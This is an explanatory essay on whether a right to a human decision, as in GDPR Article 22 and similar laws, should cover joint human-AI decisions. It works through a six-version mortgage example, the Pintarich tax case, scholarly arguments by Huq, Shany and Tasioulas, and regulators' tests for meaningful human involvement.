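# When AI helps to decide: which decisions would a right to a human decision cover?

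## What is a right to a human decision, and what is a joint decision?

A right to a human decision is a legal or moral claim to have a decision about oneself made by a person, or reviewed by a person with the power to change it. It concerns decisions with real consequences for someone, such as whether a bank lends the money for a house, whether a welfare office pays a benefit, or how a court rules. Software can make some of these decisions alone, but often a program computes a score, summarizes the file or proposes an outcome, and an official or employee signs the decision. A joint decision is one in which both an AI output and a person's judgment play some part. It is not obvious whether the right covers joint decisions, because in some sense a human did decide.

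The right is older than today's AI. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces it from a French law of 1978 through the EU's data protection directive of 1995 to a Chinese statute of 2021 and an African Union convention that entered into force in 2023. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), names the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the right's endorsers. Much of this support takes the form of AI ethics guidelines, which give a refused applicant little basis for a court claim. The American endorsement looks weak if it rests on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which offered people an opt-out from automated systems only "where appropriate". Shany (2025), in *The Need for and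 Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, lists the Blueprint as abandoned.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known version of the right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article's first paragraph gives people the right not to be "subject to a decision based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her".

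The GDPR does not define "decision". According to Recital 71, one of the regulation's explanatory paragraphs, a decision "may include a measure". This suggests that the term covers more than formal rulings, and freezing someone's account would plausibly count.

Whether Article 22 covers a joint decision depends on the word "solely". The examples in recital 71 are decisions "without any human intervention", and the Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the Irish regulator's guide for the public, defines automated processing in much the same way. Read literally, this puts a decision outside Article 22 if a person has any part in it. British law, which inherited the GDPR and has since amended it, has a more demanding test. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase that *Unequal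 Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on algorithmic discrimination, quotes from the statute. If a clerk signs whatever appears on the screen, the decision falls outside Article 22 on the literal reading but may still count as solely automated under the British wording. The term "fully automated decision" is best kept for the British sense of a decision with no meaningful human involvement, whether or not somebody signed it.

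A decision has legal effects when it changes what someone may claim or must do, such as when it ends a benefit or cancels a contract. "Similarly significantly" extends the right to decisions that don't change a person's legal position but affect them about as seriously. A refused mortgage fits better in this second category, because nobody has a general legal entitlement to a loan. The recital's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human intervention.

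Profiling is automated processing of personal data that evaluates something about a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or movements. Credit scoring is a standard example. The word "including" makes profiling one example of automated processing, not an extra condition. A program that rejects every application with a missing payslip makes automated decisions without profiling anyone. Profiling also doesn't always lead to a decision, since a bank may score its customers and then ignore the scores. The African Union's Malabo Convention is narrower on this point, because its ban, as Shany quotes it, covers only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone.

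Much of the protection then falls away under the second paragraph. An organisation may automate a decision fully in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on contract or consent must provide its own safeguards. Under the third paragraph, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under the fourth paragraph, even a permitted automated decision may not be based on sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, unless the person has explicitly consented or a substantial public interest justifies it. Safeguards are again necessary. Recital 71 goes further than the article. It adds an explanation of the decision to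 the safeguards and would exclude children from such decisions altogether.

Under one of the exceptions, a bank may use software to refuse mortgage applicants if it can show that it needs automation to conclude its loan contracts. The applicant has only the right to have a person look at the refusal afterwards.

That claim is uncertain. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper on how to explain automated decisions, raises the question of whether the three safeguards form a package or stand separately. If they stand separately, an applicant could contest a refusal without asking for a person, and the bank could answer with a second decision from its software. The paper also considers what "human intervention" might mean. One possibility is that a person decides again without algorithmic help and disregards everything the algorithm suggested. That person may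 still have seen the suggestion, whereas a fresh review is a new decision by a person who has not seen the AI output. The text of Article 22 does not expressly require a fresh review.

Lawyers also describe the first paragraph in two ways. Shany calls it an opt-out rule with exceptions. *Unequal Uncertainty* and AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, treat it as a general ban. A ban binds the bank even if no applicant complains, while an opt-out helps only those who know about it and use it.

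The European Commission wants to move away from the ban as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. An early compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments then settled their negotiating position, which the Council announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament begin only once the Parliament has a position too, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The 2016 wording remains the law until the two agree on a text.

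### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision* describes the right as a mandate that humans review important decisions made by AI algorithms and have final authority over them. Its examples are housing-loan eligibility and judicial rulings. The paper distinguishes three forms. A right to contest lets the person affected take a decision to a human reviewer after the AI has made it. A right to opt out lets the person ask for a human decision maker instead of the AI. The third form excludes machines entirely from particular kinds of decisions, and a strict version does so regardless of what the individual applicant prefers.

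Existing laws mix these forms. The third paragraph of Article 22 gives a right to contest. The first paragraph is an opt-out or, if read as a ban, a partial exclusion, since it excludes only machines that act alone. China's statute gives people a right to an explanation and a right to reject a decision made only by automated means. The Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, Convention 108+, requires less. Shany quotes its rule that nobody should face a significant, solely automated decision without having their views taken into consideration, but that wording does not guarantee that a person will make the decision again.

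All the forms depend on being able to tell a human decision from an AI decision. According to the ICML paper, the distinction is not always clear, and hybrid human-AI decision makers will blur it further. An applicant who wants to contest an AI decision must first establish that the decision counts as the AI's, and the bank can point to the officer who signed it. An applicant who opts out may get an officer who consults the same score. A legislature that excludes machines from criminal sentencing still has to decide whether a judge may read a machine-written summary of the evidence.

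### Where a person can enter

A lending decision typically has four stages. First, the bank gathers data such as the application form, accounts and a credit record. A model then turns the data into a score, such as an estimated probability that the applicant will stop repaying. Next, a rule turns the score into a recommendation. If the rule is to refuse anyone above 8 per cent and the model puts this applicant at 11 per cent, the recommendation is to refuse. Finally, a signature or its electronic equivalent puts the recommendation into effect, and the bank sends the refusal.

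People can play different roles at each of these stages. Somebody chose the data, built the model and settled on 8 per cent without considering this applicant. An employee may correct a wrong income figure before scoring, which can reverse the outcome without anyone judging whether to lend. An officer may weigh the score against the rest of the file, or may see only the word "refuse" and a space for a signature. If the applicant complains after the refusal, a reviewer may become involved. A right to a human decision mostly concerns people who look at the individual case. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) doubts that this focus still works and instead proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop".

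One way to sort these arrangements is by how often the program must request input from the person. PaperNotes, a site that summarises research papers, describes a formal classification of this kind. In "trivial monitoring", the program never requests input. The person can only stop it, and a stopped program produces no output. In an "endpoint action", the program requests input exactly once, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the result. In "involved interaction", the person takes part along the way.

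In the monitoring case, a supervisor with an emergency switch can stop mortgage refusals from going out, but every refusal that does go out is the same as it would have been with nobody on duty. It would be odd to call those human decisions. The endpoint case is harder because the officer formally controls the whole outcome and could always answer "lend", but in practice may never do so. If the officer signs off on the machine's result without really considering it, the review is nominal, and counting questions cannot distinguish it from a careful one.

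Some designs limit what the software may do alone. In *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed system for allocating humanitarian aid, the program ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own. A person makes the final decision and can ask for the reasons behind a ranking. This prevents fully automated refusals, but the program still influences the decision because the reviewer sees households already scored and ranked. *AllotNet* acknowledges that human oversight is no guarantee.

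### One loan application, six ways

A self-employed translator whose income varies from month to month applies for a loan to buy a flat. The bank has an internal rule on how to count irregular income. It refuses the loan in every version of this example below, and the versions differ only in how the bank reaches that decision.

1. A loan officer reads the file and decides without AI.
2. The officer reads the file and asks a chatbot what the rule on irregular income means, without mentioning the applicant.
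3. The officer reads an AI summary of the file and decides.
4. The officer sees an AI score among other papers, such as the accounts and the valuation of the flat, and decides.
5. The software recommends refusal, and the officer signs.
6. The software issues the refusal, and nobody at the bank looks at the case.

Version 1 is a human decision and version 6 is a fully automated one. Versions 2 to 5 are joint decisions, at least formally. In versions 3, 4 and 5, the officer receives a case-specific output, meaning something an AI produced about this applicant. The chatbot's answer in version 2 is about a rule and would be the same for any applicant.

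The versions are ordered roughly by how much of the visible work the software does. This order may not match AI influence, which is the difference the AI output makes compared with what the same officer would have decided without it. In version 2, a wrong answer from the chatbot could convince the officer that the rule excludes all income from contracts shorter than a year, and that mistake alone could lead the officer to reject the application. In version 3, the summary may contain no view on whether to lend, but if it omits a new two-year contract, an officer who relies on it won't consider that contract. In version 4, the officer might glance at the score and find that it only agrees with the accounts. In version 5, the signature looks the same whether the officer spent an hour or ten seconds on the file.

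A trigger is the condition that brings a decision under the right. There are three candidates, and at first sight they divide the six versions like this:

| Trigger | Clearly covered | Depends on the details | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 6 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A threshold of AI influence | 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| Any use of AI | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | none | 1 |

Article 22 applies only to fully automated decisions. It is uncertain whether it covers version 5, because that depends on whether the officer's signature was only a nominal review. A threshold would extend the right to a joint decision if the AI output made enough of a difference to it. Version 5 is the most likely of the four to qualify, but whether it does depends on where the threshold is set and how much difference the output made in the particular case.

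The simplest trigger to state is any use of AI, and some existing wording comes close to it. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), an introductory guide, lists the familiar right against solely automated decisions. It also lists a right to contest decisions "informed and/or made by" an AI system and to have a person review them, which would cover at least versions 3 to 6. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making governs systems that assist or replace the judgment of human decision makers. The directive binds federal institutions, so it does not apply to the translator's bank. For systems at the two highest of its impact levels, it requires specific points of human involvement and a final decision by a human. An officer who signs a recommendation to refuse, as in version 5, could meet the requirement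 for a final human decision without having changed anything.

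## Where would each purpose of the right draw the line?

In version 5 of the loan example, the officer who signs a recommendation to refuse adds a human element to the decision, but so do the people who built the software. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that every machine decision contains some human element, so a right to "some human element" would give people nothing they don't already have. What the right should require instead depends on its purpose, and its defenders have proposed several.

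### People before and after the machine

Even the automatic refusal in version 6 depends on human work. People design the model, choosing, for example, between a neural network (layers of connected units whose settings change during training) and a collection of decision trees. For a neural network, they also decide how many layers to use and how to connect them. Huq regards these as value-laden choices that the algorithm cannot make for its designer. People also select, label and clean the training data, which often records other people's past behaviour. A model trained on old arrest records may reproduce the prejudices of the officers who made the arrests. Once the model is in use, people check its results and maintain the machines it runs on.

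If an engineer's work on the model counted as human involvement, no decision would ever be "based solely on automated processing", and Article 22 would cover nothing. Huq calls such earlier calibration "cold comfort, or no comfort at all". For a decision to count as human, Huq would require human judgment after the machine has classified the particular applicant. Huq compares this requirement to a legal standard such as "drive reasonably", which officials interpret after the driving, whereas a speed limit specifies in advance what is allowed.

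The timing test deals with the engineers, but it is less helpful with joint decisions. In versions 4 and 5 the officer acts after the machine, so both pass the test, however little attention the officer gives the file. Huq recognizes this gap but leaves it open. "Meaningful" review could mean reconsidering the merits, or only checking that the procedure and software worked properly.

Versions 2 and 3 raise a different difficulty, because neither the chatbot nor the summary classifies the translator, so human judgment has no classification to come after. The test does give a sensible answer when the person decides before the machine. Suppose an officer studies the file and approves the loan, and an automatic fraud filter then blocks it. The officer did far more work than the one in version 5, but the filter made the refusal, and the applicant has good reason to want a person to look at it.

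Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, also exclude designers, and they consider a human "in the loop" only if someone has meaningful influence over particular cases. This requirement is still lenient, because they count moving a case up or down the queue as influence. A loan officer could meet it without having the power to approve a loan.

### Authority, cause and reasons

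"The officer decided" can mean that the officer had the authority to give either answer. It can also mean that the officer's judgment caused the outcome, so a different judgment would have changed it. Or it can mean that the officer held the reasons for the refusal and acted on them.

In version 1, with no AI, all three would normally be true. In version 5, the officer may have only the authority. In version 2, the officer has the authority and sincerely holds a reason, but if the chatbot misstated the rule on irregular income, its mistake caused the refusal. In version 4, if the score agrees with the accounts and the officer would have refused anyway, the decision is the officer's in every sense.

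An Australian tax case shows what can happen when the three diverge. The software was only a letter template, but the same legal question applies to AI. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The official handling the request keyed some information into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced a letter stating that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 and that this sum included interest. The official didn't read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the office waived only a small part of the interest.

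Pintarich argued that the office had already waived the rest in its letter and could not decide again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges accepted that his reading of the letter was the natural one but ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest needs "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, so nobody had decided to waive it. The High Court refused permission to appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

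The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practice, and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. He likened the official to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" now that software can produce decisions without human mental input. The majority conceded that the outcome might look unfair but thought such cases would be rare, which Kerr doubted.

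The official had the authority to waive the interest, though he mistakenly believed he didn't, and he caused the letter to go out. But he had no reason for waiving the interest and had not even thought of doing so, and the majority found that decisive. Requiring a human mind allowed a government office to disown its own letter, although such a requirement might be expected to protect people from machines. If a court reasoned the same way about version 6, the bank would have made no decision, and the translator might have nothing to contest. The majority did not go that far, since they accepted that their description of a decision may not suit every legal question. A right to a human decision would be safer if a court first treated anything the recipient could reasonably take for a decision as one, and then asked whether a person had made it.

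### Accuracy

One purpose of the right is to catch mistakes. As Huq describes it, American constitutional law requires a process that keeps errors acceptably low over many cases, rather than a correct result for each person. He argues that machines often make fewer errors than people on predictions that either could make, and that adding a human reviewer can increase errors. His argument is about decisions by the state, so it applies to a bank only by analogy.

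Suppose software refuses 1,000 loan applicants, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer checks all the refusals and corrects 30 of the mistakes, but also approves 40 people who will not repay. The review has increased the number of errors from 50 to 60.

Whether this is a loss depends on how one weighs the errors. Wrongful refusals fell from 50 to 20, and a defender of the right could say that it exists to prevent those errors. Criminal law weighs errors unequally too, accepting some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. Huq answers that a mistaken approval also has victims. In a welfare system, money paid to someone who doesn't qualify is no longer available to someone who does.

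Huq's evidence that human review does harm is uneven. He cites directly relevant studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. He also notes that differences in sentencing between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. But more variation does not necessarily mean more error, as Huq acknowledges in a footnote, because judges may have had good reasons for treating some offenders differently.

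Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be quantified, and that this changes the nature of the decision. A bank officer might ask whether it is reasonable to lend to this translator, while a credit model estimates the chance that people with similar data will stop paying. Its estimate could be very accurate and still leave part of the officer's question unanswered.

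Accuracy therefore does not separate human decisions from machine decisions. Version 2 fails if the chatbot gets the rule wrong, and version 3 fails if the summary omits an important contract. Version 6 passes if the model is good, while version 1 fails if the bank's officers are careless. A later section covers the empirical question of whether people and AI do better together than apart.

### Being heard

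Sometimes only the applicant knows what is wrong. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for federal housing assistance failed because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq has several replies to this argument for human review, though it seems a good one. Some people who appeal will have a good case, as Catherine Taylor did, but others, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will have none. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and a reviewer has no easy way of telling the two groups apart. Huq also considers a narrower right, under which only people just over the cut-off could appeal. At the translator's bank, which refuses anyone above 8 per cent, an applicant at 9 per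 cent might then be able to appeal, but one at 30 per cent would not. He thinks the same problem of separating good cases from bad ones would remain.

He adds that many decisions apply closed rules. If the law lists the facts that matter, any others an applicant raises are irrelevant. That is a reason to exclude new kinds of facts, but it doesn't answer a claim, like Taylor's, that the recorded facts are wrong. For wrong records, Huq would rather repair the database than correct one case at a time. That is sensible for future applicants but does little for someone who needs a home now.

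Being heard may have value regardless of the outcome. On this point, Huq looks at the American right to a lawyer, which comes close to a pure right to participate. He finds that it mostly protects people's choice of someone to speak for them, and concludes that the law places little value on taking part in person. But the right to a human decision concerns who listens, and a defendant who speaks through a lawyer is still heard by a human judge.

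John Tasioulas's *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024) opens with a passage from Plato on two ways of practising medicine. One doctor rushes from patient to patient, prescribes without listening and explains nothing. The other questions patients, teaches them and treats them only with their consent. The second is clearly the better doctor, but both are human. If the right is meant to ensure that people are heard, version 1 can fail too, because an officer working without AI might never read the translator's covering letter.

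Version 6 fails as described, because the refusal goes out with no opportunity for the applicant to respond. Version 5 fails if the officer signs without considering what the applicant wrote, and version 3 fails if the summary leaves it out. In versions 2 and 4 the officer can still listen. When Huq wrote, most such models took a fixed list of inputs. A language model can read a covering letter and change its recommendation in response, so software can now do at least the part of listening that affects the result.

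### Reasons and individual consideration

A refused applicant may want to know why. Huq answers that officials often decide without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Human thinking is opaque too, and he doubts that people are reliably easier to understand than software. He argues that machine decisions do have reasons, which people supplied when they designed the system. Somebody at the bank had a reason for the 8 per cent limit, but that reason doesn't explain why the model put the translator's application at 11 per cent, which is what the translator wants to know. Huq suggests that another program might explain the score, since researchers have built tools that explain a model's individual predictions.

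The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would let AI replace judges, in principle, if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. In Tasioulas's terms, Volokh asks only that decisions conform to the law, not that the decision-maker comply with it. A judge complies by taking the law into account and letting it guide the result. An AI system can conform without complying if it produces the right outcome and a convincing opinion through a process in which the legal rule played no part.

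This matters for version 5, because an officer who signs first and then writes a plausible explanation gives a reason for refusal, but not the bank's actual reason. That may be enough for someone who wants only a justification that stands up to criticism. It should trouble anyone who wants to know what to change before applying again, because correcting the stated fault may not change the score.

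Version 2 does rather well here. The officer can tell the translator that the bank ignores contracts shorter than a year. That reason is wrong, but it is honest, and the translator can check it by asking to see the rule. In version 3 the translator may notice that the explanation never mentions the new contract. How well version 4 does depends on how much the officer relied on the score. *What we owe to decision-subjects*, a philosophical paper, argues that using opaque AI interferes with a decision maker's ability to show the person due consideration. An officer who cannot tell what produced the 11 per cent may count the irregular income twice, once in the accounts and again inside the score. But officers also rely on surveyors whose judgment they cannot retrace, and any argument of this kind must avoid ruling that out too. The paper calls this the double standard problem.

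Due consideration is close to another purpose, the wish to be treated as an individual rather than as a member of a statistical group. Huq points out that people generalise too, and that a program can take in individual facts. But he accepts that some evidence about groups has a real defect, which he illustrates with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend who walks past sees that it is blue. Both are probably right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour.

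Huq thinks this difference matters when the state blames people for past acts. If punishment follows group statistics and not conduct, it gives nobody a reason to behave well. He sees no such objection to predictions, and a loan decision is largely a prediction. Yet the translator also has an interest in a decision that would have come out differently if the relevant facts had been different. Version 3 doesn't meet this condition if the summary omits the two-year contract, because the officer would have refused with or without it. Version 6 meets it if the model uses the contract. Version 1 doesn't if the officer turns down every self-employed applicant. So this purpose, too, sorts decisions mainly by the information that affects them and only secondarily by who makes them.

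### Dignity

Other arguments for the right depend on the decider being a person. Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, argues that power to decide someone's fate puts the decider above that person. A machine that makes important decisions about people might therefore seem to rank above them, "at least in the eyes of some". Shany also objects that algorithms deal with people's "data shadows" instead of whole persons.

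Huq distrusts appeals to dignity, a word that one survey found US Supreme Court justices using in five different senses. He also doubts that people fare better when a human judges them. A welfare applicant may have to describe her private failings to a stranger who ranks applicants quickly and may simply dislike her. An impersonal program might be less humiliating, and Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

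This reply covers how a decision feels, but the argument about rank is partly about status, and a polite machine could still have the wrong status. A better reply is that the bank, rather than the software, holds power over the translator in version 6. The bank's managers chose the software and set the limit, so an applicant who feels subordinate to a machine may be mistaken about who is in charge. Shany's claim is then about how automated decisions appear to people, which is a better reason to let those who mind opt out than to ban such decisions for everyone. Shany accepts that many people might prefer a machine.

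*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) makes a stronger claim about fewer decisions. It holds that in some cases a machine's decision would be unjust even if human experts agreed that it was right. When someone's fundamental interests are at stake, above all life and liberty, respect for dignity requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the decision. This answers Huq's complaint about vagueness, because it specifies what dignity requires. The argument would apply to a prison sentence but probably not to a loan for a flat. If it doesn't cover the loan, it gives no ground for objecting to any of the six versions.

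Version 6 fails on Shany's broader argument, and so does version 5 if the officer is not really free to depart from the recommendation. Versions 2, 3 and 4 pass because an officer who reads a summary or a score still decides the applicant's fate.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Tasioulas makes the most general case for human judgment in *Community Perspective*, an interview published by the research funder Schmidt Sciences. He argues that people value trial by their peers and democratic self-government even if an expert or a benevolent dictator would decide better. Similarly, AI might one day produce better outcomes than judges, but it would still be unclear whether it could be answerable for its decisions. He also doubts that its decisions could show the reciprocity and solidarity possible when one human judges another. This fits his criticism of AI ethics, in *Artificial Intelligence,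 Humanistic Ethics* (2022), for concentrating on satisfying as many human preferences as possible.

Tasioulas's opponents focus on results. The legal technology writer Richard Susskind advocates "outcome-thinking", which judges machines by what they deliver, however they do it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points to noise, meaning unwanted variation in human judgment. One judge may be harsher than another, or harsher than usual after a football defeat. Such variation makes it harder for officials to apply the law as announced, and an algorithm can remove it. In his chapter, Tasioulas challenges this case where it seems strongest, on consistency. But he objects there to AI that replaces appeal judges, not to AI that assists them, so his objection does not count against the joint decisions in versions 2 to 5.

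Answerability has a legal side and a moral one. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, notes that some writers want humans in control only because the law needs someone to hold responsible. Others treat human participation as essential to legitimate decisions, though Koulu thinks they seldom explain why at length. The legal need is easy to meet, because a bank is a legal person and the translator can sue it over version 6 just as over version 1. But a company's liability doesn't provide a person who can explain why the refusal was right, admit that it was wrong, or reconsider it.

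In version 5 the bank appears to provide such a person. Brennan-Marquez and co-authors study this gap between apparent and actual involvement. They sort systems by whether a human has real influence and whether a human seems to. They call a system "manifest humanity" if both are true, "full automation" if neither is, and "skeuomorphic humanity" if a human only seems to be involved. The last term comes from design features that imitate an older object, like the shutter sound on a phone camera. Their example is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who rejects a digital insurance card because the rules demand paper. The driver sees a person and may try to persuade them, but the clerk has no power to make an exception.

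Such a clerk wastes the driver's effort, and an officer with no real say wastes the translator's, because the translator will argue with the wrong person. According to Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, the mismatch deprives people of a meaningful opportunity to contest decisions. It also makes democratic control harder, since the public cannot debate automation that it doesn't know about. Version 5 can be worse than version 6 on this ground, because an applicant who receives an openly automatic refusal knows that nobody has looked at the case yet.

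They think appearances have some value. Many people want a human to deliver a grave diagnosis, even if a machine made it, and an American judge must step aside when there is merely an appearance of bias. But neither example requires deception. A bank employee can ring the translator with bad news and explain that software made the decision.

The opposite mismatch, "faux automation", occurs when hidden people do work that seems to be done by a machine. One company used contract workers to type up receipts that customers thought its software was scanning. If a bank's "instant automated decision" came from an officer, the translator would have had a human decision without knowing it, and might ask for a second one. The bank would have satisfied the right in substance, but the applicant could not tell whom to hold to account.

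### Do the purposes add up to a right?

Huq concludes that no purpose justifies a general right to a human decision. He also considers wider benefits, such as slowing the state down, limiting the power of large organisations, or letting the law develop case by case. He thinks an individual right would serve these aims poorly, because it depends on scattered people choosing to use it against much stronger institutions. He would limit machines on technical grounds instead, and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

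The technical limits exclude machines from many decisions. Huq says machines are unsuitable if there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, and for now also if the decision has an ethical component, as he accepts many questions in civil and criminal trials do. So he disagrees with defenders of the right mainly about high-volume predictions, such as those in welfare, hiring and bail, and perhaps credit. These limits depend on the technology, though he expected machines to remain unfit for ethical decisions for the foreseeable future. Someone who thinks a defendant is owed a human judge on principle would not want that right to depend on such a forecast.

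Shany reaches the opposite conclusion by a different argument. The right doesn't fit comfortably within existing human rights such as privacy or due process, so it would have to be a new one. To become a human right, it would need to belong to everyone, be impossible to lose, and oblige states to protect people from companies as well as from officials. New human rights usually come with a moral case, an analysis of the problem they solve, and broad political support. Shany finds the moral case in the concerns lawmakers raise, including arbitrariness, discrimination, missing accountability and harm to dignity. He thinks the right is well on its way to recognition, though he found in 2023 that its proponents seldom claimed broad political support across nations.

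The spread of such laws shows that legislators want the right, but not that their reasons are good, and Huq had already attacked most of those reasons. A right that nobody can lose is also in some tension with Article 22, which lets a bank fully automate a decision with the customer's explicit consent. Shany notes that most human rights allow restrictions, but he has in mind restrictions that protect other people or important public interests.

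Still, Huq may be too strict in judging each purpose separately. For nearly every one, he finds that something else would serve it better: improved data for accuracy, explanation software for reasons, and audits for catching errors. But a competent reviewer with time and authority could listen to the translator, correct the record, explain the result and answer for it, all in one conversation. The purposes together might therefore justify the right even if no single one does. The reviewer would have to meet a high standard, since an officer who signs recommendations without reading them serves none of these purposes.

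### From purposes to triggers

The purposes support different triggers, and one of them supports none.

| Purpose | Loan versions that fail | Closest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whichever produce the worst errors, possibly 1 | None |
| Being heard | 6; 5 if nobody considers the applicant's points; 3 if the summary omits them | Threshold of AI influence |
| Receiving reasons | 5 in most cases; 6 unless the software explains itself; 4 if the officer relied on an unexplained score | Threshold of AI influence |
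| Individual consideration | Any in which relevant facts could not have changed the result, often 3 or 5 | Threshold of AI influence, but only roughly |
| Dignity | 6; 5 if the officer is not free to disagree | Full automation |
| Accountability | 5 if the review is nominal; 6 if nobody can reopen the case | Full automation, if it includes nominal review |

Being heard, receiving reasons and receiving individual consideration are the purposes that would extend the right furthest into joint decisions. But a careless officer can defeat these purposes without any AI, and good software might partly serve them. Dignity and accountability require a person, but a modest human role can satisfy them if that person is really free to decide. A legislature that wants the right to cover AI summaries and scores therefore cannot rely on dignity alone. It has to show that those outputs keep the officer from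 hearing the people affected, considering their cases individually or explaining the decisions.

None of the purposes directly supports applying the right whenever AI is used. In version 2, the chatbot's mistake about the rule wrongs the translator, but a human colleague could have made the same mistake. A trigger this broad needs a different justification, such as the difficulty of proving afterwards how much the AI influenced the decision.

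## Should the right apply only to fully automated decisions?

Full automation is the most common trigger for the right, used in Article 22 of the GDPR, its British successor and China's statute. A joint decision falls outside the right once the person's part in it is meaningful. If the translator's loan officer seriously considers the software's recommendation and then follows it, Article 22 doesn't entitle the translator to a human review, however much the recommendation influenced the officer. If the officer merely signs, the bank has made an automated decision. The bank then needs one of the article's three exceptions, and in most cases it must let the translator ask for a human reviewer. The right's reach therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "meaningful", a word Article 22 doesn't use.

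### What makes human involvement meaningful?

The EU's data protection authorities decided early that having a person sign off a decision is not enough to take it outside Article 22. Their joint body at the time, the Article 29 Working Party, issued guidelines on automated decisions in 2017 and revised them in 2018; lawyers usually call them WP251. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing a decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. But if software produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other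 factors into account before deciding, the decision is not solely automated.

WP251 does not bind courts, but it yields a workable definition. Human involvement is meaningful if the person considers the case and has the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. The Working Party named authority and competence. It also required the person to consider all the relevant data, which is possible only with access to that data and time to read it.

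Each condition can fail separately at the translator's bank. An officer lacks authority if the lending system lets them enter only a refusal for applicants above 8 per cent, and lacks competence if nobody has explained what the score measures. They lack information if the screen shows the recommendation without the accounts, and time if they must clear 200 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves under two and a half minutes for each. An officer who has all four may still confirm an afternoon's refusals without opening any of the files.

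The first four conditions describe a job, so an inspector can check them against staff rules, training records and workloads. The last condition depends on what the officer did with a particular file. Two applicants whom the same officer refused on the same day may therefore have different rights, and neither can tell from the letter which rights they have.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is a more detailed official treatment. The Dutch data protection authority issued it for consultation in March 2025 and planned a revised version for later that year. It gives organisations questions to work through and warns them not to treat these as a checklist. The authority drew on WP251, academic work, a few court decisions and its staff's experience, and it concedes that nobody has fully defined "meaningful" yet. It cites two researchers who found that the few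 precedents from the EU's highest court and national courts don't make the term easier to define.

The document first says that assessors, its term for the reviewing employees, should be able to judge whether the algorithm uses the right data and to add other factors that matter. If they can't, the decision could still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the assessor notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum look like a sign of fraud, but a person would quickly recognise the typing error. In a third, an address field is empty because the authorities are protecting that person's address.

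In all three cases the assessor has information that the program lacks, or sees the significance of something that the program handles badly. The document therefore considers whether assessors have more information than the algorithm, whether they can get more, and whether they can correct or disregard what the algorithm used. At the bank, that would mean an officer who can phone the translator about a gap in income and then change the figure. The document would limit the search for information, since further questions can themselves burden the person concerned.

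The paper is more tentative about "human discretion". It lists qualities that scholars have suggested people bring to a decision, including empathy, conscience, experience and creativity. In its example, an assessor interviews a job applicant and finds too little leadership ability, but an algorithm has already given the applicant a 9 for leadership based on the cover letter. The assessor may be free to reject the applicant, but starts to doubt an impression that is harder to explain than a number. An assessor can therefore have the formal authority to disagree with an algorithm and still find it hard to use that authority.

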